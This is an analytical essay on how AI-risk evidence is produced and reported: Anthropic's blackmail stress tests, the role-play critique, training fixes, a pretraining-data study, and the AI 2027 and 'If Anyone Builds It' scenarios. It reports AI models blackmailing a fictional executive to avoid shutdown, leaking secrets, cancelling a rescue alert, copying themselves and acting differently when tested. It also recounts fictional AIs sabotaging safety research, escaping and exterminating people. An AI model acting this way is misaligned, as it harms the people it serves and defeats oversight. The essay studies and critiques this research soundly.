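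Direct instructions reduced blackmail and leaking but did not stop either. Instructions that included a ban on using people's personal affairs as leverage cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. The same instructions prohibited disclosing confidential information to outsiders, but with both pressures present, the model still leaked in 75% of runs, down from 96%.

### The caveats and the headlines

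Anthropic wrote that it knew of no case of this kind in real use, involving its own models or anyone else's, and that it did not expect such scenarios to be common. It acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, when a real workplace would usually offer other options. It also raised the possibility of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown in the first act should go off later. The model read about the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails, so it may have been inclined to use the affair to try to stop the shutdown.

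The first headlines left out most of this. The title of Fortune's story by Nolan (2025), *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, didn't mention that the engineer was invented, although the summary underneath called the test fictional. The news agency AFP published Urbain (2025), *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*. The full headline mentioned stress tests, but Anthropic's scenarios didn't show any model learning to do these things, and the man threatened was a fictional executive, not the model's creator.

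Some mistakes were about numbers. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, explained that Anthropic had limited the models' choices, but wrongly said that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%, when seven models had lower rates. The error probably came from the chart near the top of Anthropic's own article, which shows only five models, with DeepSeek's bar the lowest.

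Some coverage also misreported the results of the most extreme test, in which Johnson is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Anthropic called the test "extremely contrived" and said it designed the scenario to find out whether models have limits they will not cross. It published results for only ten models, but RealKM (2025) reported that seven of 16 chose the lethal option in more than half their trials. Anthropic had excluded models that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of runs when the scenario gave them no reason to let Johnson die. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert and GPT-4.5 did so in 7% of runs, yet Lawfare wrote that "essentially every" model was willing to attempt blackmail, espionage and "even murder".

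The 96% figure is the chance of blackmail in one scenario, which the researchers had tuned on the model being tested. The chance that an email assistant blackmails a real person also depends on how often it faces such a dilemma, which the study did not measure. Suppose that one working session in ten million presents a comparable dilemma and that the model then behaves as Opus 4 did. The risk in any one session would be negligible, but a provider running a hundred million sessions a day would see nearly ten blackmail attempts daily. The finding could therefore matter even if blackmail were rare in ordinary use, but readers cannot tell from a headline about a "96% blackmail rate" whether the figure describes the test scenario or ordinary use.

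### Mitchell's role-play argument

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in a July 2025 column in *Science* that the models were role-playing. Training on an enormous amount of human writing teaches a model to produce language that fits a given role, and the prompt supplies the role. Here the prompt described "Alex, an advanced artificial intelligence" who was about to be shut down, and included ample hints that blackmail was an option. This scenario very likely resembled many stories in the training data about machines that attack people to protect themselves. Mitchell announced the column in her newsletter post *Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing*, and wendywee quotes its central passage in *Not a Mastermind*.

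Mitchell extends the argument to the models' written reasoning. Anthropic had treated this reasoning as evidence of calculation, because several models noted that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. On Mitchell's account, a model that has learned to write out its reasoning will give a fuller version of what the character would plausibly think, which need not reflect any motive of the model's own.

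In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers told Opus 4 that it was either in an evaluation or in real use and asked it to decide which before acting. In 500 runs, it said the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed in 55.1% of those runs. It said it was in a test 64.8% of the time and blackmailed in only 6.5% of those runs. If the model had been playing along with what it recognised as fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it said it was in a test.

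The result does not refute Mitchell. A character in a thriller believes the danger is real, so a model that writes "this is real" may just be playing that character more fully, and one that writes "this is a test" may be playing a well-behaved test subject. Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. The experiment also shows that the behaviour is easily changed. Without the question, Opus 4's blackmail rate in the blackmail scenarios had been at least 86%. With it, the published percentages imply a rate between 16% and 30% across all 500 runs, depending on what the model did in the runs where it gave no verdict.

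Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) applies a similar criticism to Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement. Hinton told an audience in London in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server when it learned it would be replaced, and that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". The magazine compared his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The testers had told the chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost" and had planted an email explaining how it could copy itself. Hinton replied with the argument behind Bostrom's paperclips, that an intelligent agent will want to survive because it needs to survive to achieve its goals. Mitchell answered that people don't behave like that, since someone who agrees to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start gathering resources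 to make sure nobody can stop them.

The magazine concludes that there is no reason to fear AI systems tricking or destroying people to avoid shutdown "unless, of course, we tell them to". That conclusion fits the Apollo test better than Anthropic's, in which Opus 4 was not following instructions when it threatened Johnson. It blackmailed him in most runs when it had no assigned goal, and in more than a third of runs after an explicit instruction that should have ruled it out.

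Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that if people give these systems access to their bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing". But she disputes that a threatening email shows that a machine wants to survive. Which explanation is correct affects what engineers should do. wendywee distinguishes "dumb dangerous" systems, which imitate scheming when a prompt invites it, from "deliberate dangerous" ones, which have hidden goals. The imitators should be more predictable and easier to repair once engineers find the flaw. If the public mistakes a design flaw for cunning, money may go into searching for a hidden schemer instead of fixing the flaw.

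### What apes taught the UK AI Security Institute

*Lessons from a Chimp* appeared the same summer. The paper accepts that AI systems might scheme, which it defines as pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically. Summerfield and colleagues think this is possible because badly specified rewards already lead to unwanted behaviour, human writing is full of deceptions that a model could copy, and AI agents already set their own intermediate goals.

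In their account, the attempt to teach apes language went wrong in four ways. An astonishing hypothesis excited both scientists and the press. Researchers had few safeguards against their own hopes, and one couple raised their chimpanzee, Washoe, much like a child. Researchers also relied on anecdotes, such as Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such a pair would occur by chance. They had no clear theory of what would count as language, so they could not rule out the mundane possibility that apes made signs almost at random until food arrived.

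Summerfield and colleagues make four related criticisms of research on scheming and propose a remedy for each. They say that not every criticism applies to every study, and the blackmail study is less open to some than to others.

| Criticism | Remedy | How it applies to the blackmail study |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claims rest on anecdotes | Report how often a behaviour occurs, and in what circumstances | Anthropic gives rates from 100 runs per model, though it introduces them with one lurid email |
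| Studies lack hypotheses and control conditions | Add a comparison that could reveal a more ordinary explanation | The control removes the threat and the goal conflict, but it removes the plot along with them |
| The theory is weak or unclear | Define scheming, then vary prompts and training to find what produces it | Anthropic varies the pressures, but cannot separate self-preservation from poor reasoning or suspicion of the set-up |
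| Researchers exaggerate what they found | Avoid unduly mentalistic language | Anthropic writes that models "intentionally choose harmful actions" |

The weak control is the most serious of these problems. To separate scheming from confusion about conflicting instructions, Summerfield and colleagues suggest keeping the conflict but changing the cover story. A researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also inform it that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts as often as it wavers over a shutdown, its behavior looked menacing only because of the story. An equivalent test for the blackmail study would keep the goal, the obstacle and the forbidden way around it, but remove the affair and the AI's impending shutdown. The espionage scenario partly does this, because it has no shutdown, and most models still misbehaved in it.

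They also compare a model to an actor, since we can't infer from a convincing performance as a gangster how the actor behaves at home. The comparison is a good reason not to read beliefs and desires into the emails. It is less reassuring about what a model will do, because an actor knows when the play is over, while a model with access to a company's real email has only the text to go on, and that text may resemble a script.

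Elsewhere Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model that can scheme but has no tendency to poses a lesser risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This argument does not apply to Opus 4, which was not fully compliant and had a 37% blackmail rate even after Anthropic had told it not to blackmail.

### Why stress tests are contrived

Anthropic's defence is that it was looking for failures before they happen, and a test run under ordinary conditions will usually miss a rare failure. Closing off the harmless options also let the researchers compare 16 models on the same measure. If each model could have resisted in a dozen ways, its misbehaviour would have been scattered across a dozen categories.

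Engineers in other fields routinely test products under extreme, staged conditions. Car makers drive cars into concrete blocks without predicting that their customers will do the same. But they can rely on metal to crumple the same way on a public road as in the laboratory, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on the story it has been given. Anthropic compared "real" and "test" situations to find out how much the setting matters, and found that it matters a lot. The model may behave worse when it believes the situation is real.

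The role-play objection also supports one of the defence's better arguments. If a few emails can lead a model to play a villain, anyone who can email it may be able to do the same. The supposed rival company in the espionage test offered no proof of its identity, and every model handed over the blueprints at least some of the time. Anthropic compared this to people falling for phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone trustworthy. A company that installs such an assistant needs it to behave well even in odd and melodramatic situations, because leaked plans do the same harm whether or not the assistant was playing a role.

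The study is good evidence that these models could do serious harm under pressure, and that safety training and plain instructions didn't reliably prevent it. A contrived scenario can still show that such behavior is possible, but it is weaker evidence of how often it will happen or of the models' motives. The critics are right that Anthropic's language encouraged readers to draw conclusions about both.

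A member of Anthropic's alignment team helped to explain the choice of plot, telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That aim is legitimate, but it conflicts with good measurement. A researcher who wanted only to measure the effect of conflicting goals would have picked a duller story. Anthropic chose a story with an affair and a deadline, so people could easily mistake the test result for an illustration, and critics could dismiss it as one.

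Since 2025, more evidence of AI misbehavior has come from outside laboratories. Common Dreams reported on a British study that found chatbots increasingly "going rogue", and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### "Teaching Claude Why"

In May 2026 Anthropic published an account of what had gone wrong. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail:

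- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was accidentally rewarding such behaviour.
- Claude had drawn a bad lesson from other parts of its training, such as the parts meant to improve its abilities.
- The safety training had gaps, so in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on behaviour it had learned in pretraining.

They favour the explanation that the safety training had gaps. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations with a user, without tools such as an email account. This had been enough while people mainly chatted with the model, but it did not cover the situations faced by an agent that reads email and acts on it. Further training on harmless behaviour also improved the models' behaviour, which should not have happened if that training were causing the problem.

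Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude then treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is roughly what one would expect from Mitchell's argument. Post-training had taught the model how a character called Claude behaves, and the model applied this less reliably to characters with other names.

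The researchers say the model "most likely" learned its expectations about other AIs from science fiction, in which AIs often behave worse than Anthropic would like. They tested whether new material could change those expectations, but did not test the explanation itself by removing the science fiction. For the new material, they had a model write stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though they contained no blackmail plots.

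Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a very similar temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the assistant's responses also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma, brought it close to zero. Examples of good reasoning therefore reduced misbehaviour more than examples of correct behaviour alone, even when the reasoning concerned someone else's problem.

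The other figures come from the blackmail test alone. Training experimental models on both documents about the constitution and positive fictional stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result doesn't show how much the stories contributed, but other experiments found that adding stories to such documents reduced misbehaviour further. The researchers say they don't know what makes the stories work. Many of them portray an AI with good "mental health" that sets boundaries and stays calm in difficult conversations, but any stories about kind and ethical machines might work equally well.

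Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. There are reasons to be cautious about this result. According to Silicon Canals, a footnote makes an exception for Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate was below 1%, and warns that later models may have read about the test in pretraining. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the test, and it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those scenarios. Because a model trained this way can do well on the test without learning to behave well in other situations, the researchers came to prefer training material that looks nothing like the test.

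### How a hypothesis became a culprit

The explanation lost its qualifications as it was retold. The technical article named science fiction as the most likely source of Claude's expectations, a guess about one part of the favoured hypothesis. The public version did not mention science fiction, but on X Anthropic wrote that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports. Anthropic kept the word "believe" but reduced its account of the gaps in its own training to a remark that post-training "wasn't making it better".

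Headline writers worked from the post. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* relayed a TechCrunch story under a title that omitted the word "believe". IFLScience announced that "the culprit is… science fiction writers". The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) added Reddit threads about Skynet and fan fiction about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*, neither of which Anthropic had mentioned. Further down, the article called the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete. It also said that Anthropic's new stories put fictional AIs in the same kind of situation as Kyle Johnson's assistant, although the researchers had stressed that they did not.

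Silicon Canals corrected its article on 3 October 2026, nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement. It acknowledged that the original had presented science fiction "as a proven cause" and had overgeneralised both the 96% rate and the later scores of zero. The revised version distinguishes the researchers' preferred hypothesis from what they had shown.

Anthropic is partly responsible, because its post put the most quotable part of the explanation first. Futurism complained that the company was blaming "the internet at large" for its own product's behaviour. That is a fair criticism of the post but not of the research, which attributed the behaviour mostly to Anthropic's safety training. All developers train their models on similar internet text, and each is responsible for training its model to behave well regardless.

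### Does writing about dangerous AI make AI worse?

Anthropic's experiments show that good stories can improve a model, but not that bad stories damaged it, because a fix can work without revealing what caused the problem. To find out, a researcher has to train otherwise similar models on different amounts of writing about AI.

Yudkowsky's reply to people who mention *Terminator* assumes that a film about hostile machines has no effect on whether machines turn out hostile. That assumption fails for a model that learns from scripts, reviews and arguments about the film. If fiction can influence a model, so can sober warnings, because papers about deception and power-seeking also describe AIs behaving that way.

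*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study of this, and it was conducted independently of Anthropic. It compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The first learned from ordinary web text. The second learned from web text filtered with a list of terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other. These documents included mock research papers, news articles and science fiction passages.

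The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. One set of questions drew on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers wrote synthetic documents to match it. They held back another set, based on textbooks, to test whether any effect would spread to situations the documents had not covered.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions matched by the documents | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
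|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Models chose better when text about AI was removed from their training data, so existing writing about AI seems to do some harm. It is unclear which writing is responsible, because the filter removed news reports and technical papers as well as novels. Adding bad examples had a much weaker effect than the headlines about Claude would suggest. The rate of bad choices rose by six points on questions similar to those in the added documents, and not at all on the others. Picking at random between the two options would give a rate of 50%, so the added documents moved the model from slightly better than chance to roughly chance.

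The harm also did not last in the main experiment. After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, the one trained on more text about misbehaving AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. They also report that adding the documents in other ways did produce a lasting increase in misbehaviour, so the timing and the mixture matter. The benefit of good examples lasted more clearly. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with added good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

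Choosing between two written answers is very different from running an email account. Claude 4's safety training worked in conversation but failed when the model had tools, so a larger model acting as an agent might respond differently to the same training text. On this evidence, though, a developer worried about what a model learns from fiction would gain more by adding good examples than by removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit even when they added the good examples only in the last tenth of the base model's training, and average performance on tests of general ability fell by at most four percentage points.

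## AI 2027 and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": arguments told as stories

Two prominent warnings of 2025 deliberately used stories, unlike Anthropic's blackmail test, which was an experiment that people could mistake for one. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in April, describes month by month how an invented American company builds superintelligence. In one of its endings, nearly everyone dies. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book of argument with an extinction story in the middle. Critics say that both works present speculation as knowledge. This charge is easier to check for *AI 2027* because it made dated predictions, some of which are now due.

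### From trend lines to a superhuman coder

AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland ranks first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the result in a livelier style.

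AI 2027 gives specific figures for computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has used 10²⁷ by late 2025 and is building data centres that could train a model with 10²⁸, about 500 times GPT-4's total.

AI 2027 forecasts coding ability using METR's time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that if the trend kept speeding up, by March 2027 AIs could do software tasks that take a skilled person years.

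A lot depends on that "if". Suppose a model in March 2025 can do tasks that take a person 15 minutes. If that length doubles every four months, it reaches 16 hours after two years. If the first doubling takes four months but each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, fourteen doublings fit into the same two years, and the length reaches about 4,100 hours, or two working years. This second curve goes to infinity less than three months later, because even an infinite number of these shrinking doublings would take only 4 ÷ 0.15, or about 27 months.

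A physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the timeline model on these grounds in June 2025, and also found that the curve on the scenario's website did not come from the model. The scenario's authors later corrected the graph. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". They wrote that forecasters disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. The project's own forecasters also disagreed. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

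The last forecast is about AI that speeds up AI research. AI 2027 expresses this speedup as a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning the discovery of better training methods. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much of this progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, good at short coding tasks and bad at long ones | 1.5 |
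| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as top experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any person at AI research | 50 |

Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and computing power grows at its usual rate, so making algorithmic progress 10 times faster makes overall progress only about five times faster. AI 2027 dates each milestone by estimating how long human researchers would need to reach it alone, then shortening that time according to how much AI would help. A step that would take people five years takes six months with a tenfold speed-up and a year with a fivefold one. Since each step produces the AI that speeds up the next, an error in the forecast for early 2027 grows through the rest of the year.

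### Where the modelling stops

AI 2027 says where its forecast becomes less certain. A note at the end of the 2026 section calls the forecast up to then "substantially more grounded than what follows", because it mostly extends existing trends in a straight line. For 2027, the scenario says progress might be up to five times slower or faster than described.

The plot also depends on Agent-4 having the wrong goals. OpenBrain trains it mainly to succeed at hard tasks and only a little to be honest, so it comes to treat honesty as a constraint to get around. AI 2027 calls its account of Agent-4's goals "our best-guess speculation" and says the literature has no consensus on the question. The account extrapolates from reward hacking, and no trend line supports it.

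In October 2027 a whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 has been sabotaging safety research, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to stop using it. The story splits in two at this point. In another note, the authors warn that they are now guessing at the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a chess player much better than themselves.

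In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and people stay in control. In the other, OpenBrain races on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins over officials and then makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. In mid-2030 their joint successor spreads biological weapons quietly through the world's cities and triggers them with a chemical spray. By 2035 the Earth is covered in laboratories, where engineered creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, sit in offices and approve of everything. These events are illustrations rather than the output of a forecasting model, and the corgi detail was presumably included for fun.

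The racing ending of *AI 2027* is hard to test. Life keeps getting better until the attack, and in 2028 the safety community becomes "the butt of jokes" because the disasters it predicted have not happened. A safe AI would look much the same from outside, so several good years would do little to refute this ending. *AI 2027* may be right that a patient deceiver would behave this way, but as a result, nearly all the parts of the scenario that people can check are in the first half.

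### The argument of the book

Yudkowsky and Soares offer no timetable. They argue that the outcome is predictable even though the date and method are not, in roughly these steps:

1. Engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read its goals off the numbers.
2. A system trained on long, difficult tasks will come to act as if it wants things, because it succeeds by pushing past obstacles.
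3. It will not want what its trainers had in mind. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people invented contraception.
4. Hardly anything a superintelligence might want would be best achieved by keeping people alive and free, which is the reasoning behind Bostrom's paperclips.
5. In a conflict with a superintelligence, humanity would lose.
6. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but the first failure on this scale would leave nobody to learn from it.

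"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" concludes that a superintelligence built by anyone with anything like present methods will kill everyone, and that governments should agree to stop all attempts to build one.

The first step is the least controversial. Reward hacking is evidence for part of the third, but cheating on a coding test does not show that a model cares nothing for people. The argument depends most on the fourth step. Thorstad's objection applies to that step, because a system with many competing values, some of them ordinary human ones, need not pursue any single goal to the point of killing everyone.

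The middle of the book tells the story of an AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and human helpers, spreads an engineered disease and in the end consumes the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares include the story for readers who cannot see how software could hurt anybody, to show one way it could do so without a robot army. They do not predict that events will go like this. They too use the example of chess, where a beginner who plays a strong program cannot foresee its moves but can be confident of losing.

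The chess comparison supports the fifth step but not the earlier ones. A chess program plays against you because somebody set up the game that way. The second, third and fourth steps have to establish that a superintelligence would be playing against humanity at all.

### Why detail persuades

A detailed story can feel more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked some to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and others to estimate the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, though a break after an invasion cannot be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the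 break easier to imagine.

AI 2027's racing ending has many such details. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, and each one is conditional on everything above it having happened.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company fully automates coding by the end of 2027 | 50% | 50% |
| Superintelligence follows within two years | 50% | 25% |
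| It has goals its developers did not intend | 60% | 15% |
| Nobody notices and stops it in time | 60% | 9% |
| It kills almost everyone | 50% | 4.5% |
| It does so in mid-2030, with germs and a chemical spray | 2% | 0.09% |

On these numbers, the complete story has a probability of about 1 in 1,100, but a reader who finds it gripping may well think it much more likely. Leaving out the last row makes the claim 50 times as probable but less gripping.

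In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses even when a particular one is unlikely. He and his co-authors also argue that concreteness makes it possible to find out later who was right, and they offered prizes for rival scenarios. The scenario exposes assumptions that a vaguer warning would have hidden. For example, from March 2027, OpenBrain's AIs reason in strings of numbers that people cannot read. *AI 2027* explains why no leading company was known to have done this yet, and acknowledges that if AIs go on reasoning mostly in honest English, the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". Critics can therefore watch for whether AIs keep reasoning in English.

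The other reply, which Yudkowsky and Soares rely on, is that the conclusion doesn't depend on one path. Suppose the last row had 50 equally likely versions, differing in date or weapon, that together made up the whole 4.5%. Showing that the chemical spray would fail would remove only one of them. This is a sound answer to critics of the spray, but it doesn't address doubts about the third row, which nearly all the paths share.

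Yudkowsky has also warned against multiplying probabilities as the table does. People who divide an outcome into many steps tend to give each a middling probability, without considering how much the earlier steps, if true, should change the probability of the later ones. For instance, a superintelligent AI is more likely to escape notice. That is a reason to choose the probabilities carefully, but they must still be very high to support the book's certainty. If each of its six steps had a 90% chance given the ones before, the conclusion would have a 53% chance. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, a reader needs to be more than 99% sure, on average, of each step. A 53% chance of extinction would still justify nearly everything the book asks governments to do, so it claims more certainty than its policy requires.

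### The reviews

Critics often call *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* overconfident. The New York Times gave it a hostile review. Gary Marcus, who reviewed it for the Times Literary Supplement, is harder to dismiss because he supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

El Louadi (2025), a Tunisian management scholar, made the most sweeping attack on the two works together in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He wrote that both rest on an intelligence explosion, in which machines redesign themselves ever faster, and that there were "exactly zero instances" of one sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. He argued that progress had followed smooth curves, people had invented every major new design, and companies were paying more for smaller gains. He concluded that the extinction thesis distracts from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in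 a few firms.

Some of this criticism was fair in November 2025. Nobody had seen an AI improve itself without limit, and El Louadi is right that the book turns a possible chain of events into a certain one. But he also attributes near-certainty to AI 2027, which has an ending where people survive and is presented as "one of many possible futures". His evidence for diminishing returns is weak. He shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains will shrink as models approach the top, whatever is happening to their abilities.

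He also sorts AI risks into "observable" and "speculative", a distinction this dispute needs, but he lists "300M+ jobs at risk" as observable. That figure is a forecast, so it belongs under "speculative", though it may be a better forecast than AI 2027's.

Other critics object to the style of thinking. The computer scientist Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls self-improving AI a trope from the 1960s that lets people "somberly discuss sci-fi scenarios" without technical detail. The charge fits AI 2027 poorly because it has plenty of technical detail, though some of that detail describes breakthroughs that nobody had made. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, assumes that the forecasters are sincere but finds them unconvincing. He thinks they present lurid endings in a clinical manner,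 and that people who truly expected the apocalypse would not be "making pretty charts about it". When he asked at a book talk why opponents of data centres keep their distance from people worried about extinction, the audience laughed. The anecdote covers only one audience, but the loss of credibility it describes has nothing to do with whether the forecasts are accurate.

### The record to late 2026

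In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, an event due 21 months after publication would arrive after 32 months. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put it at 70–90%. The February figure would have been higher, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, if they had counted each prediction separately instead of grouping them by type.

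| Prediction in AI 2027 | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025: personal-assistant agents appear but struggle to find users | OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and few people used it | On time |
| Mid-2025: a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults | 74.5% by then, 81% by the end of the year | Late |
| June 2025: the leading AI company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI reached this by October | Late |
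| 2025: the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly early |
| Late 2025: a training run far larger than any before | Probably none exceeded GPT-4.5, from February 2025 | Probably late |
| September 2026: annualised revenue of $38 billion | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion | Early |

The most important prediction, about how much AI speeds up AI research, is the hardest to score. In early 2026 it looked far too high. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the authors' own estimate, the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the authors replied that revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since passed the scenario's forecast.

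The AI 2027 team's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. At publication, the team thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, but most of their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were later. In July 2025 they made their median for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. That December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI along the way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the forecasts earlier, after coding agents improved faster than the team expected. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's was still January 2030, with a one-in-ten chance of a date after 2070.

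The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months *ahead* of AI 2027. They based this on METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to about twice its historical rate. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By then, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The scenario had dated this milestone to August 2027.

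So the story was more accurate on this point than the more careful model that replaced it. Even the most aggressive version of that model, from August, had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence why the model failed, and they posted the update in a hurry, with a warning about possible errors. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and if the true rate is at the low end of that range, the speed-up is much less surprising. The evidence for the reversal is a single estimate, though other extrapolations in the update also mostly point to 2027.

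AI 2027 compares well with other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders expected it to be a little too fast. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though the result still awaits formal validation. Eric Schmidt, the former head of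 Google, had predicted something similar in July 2025, and Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Critics who ask forecasters to answer for their wrong predictions should also answer for their own. Still, "almost everyone" is too strong for some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. Todd also notes that most people correctly expected no large effect on jobs or economic growth by now.

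### From fast progress to extinction

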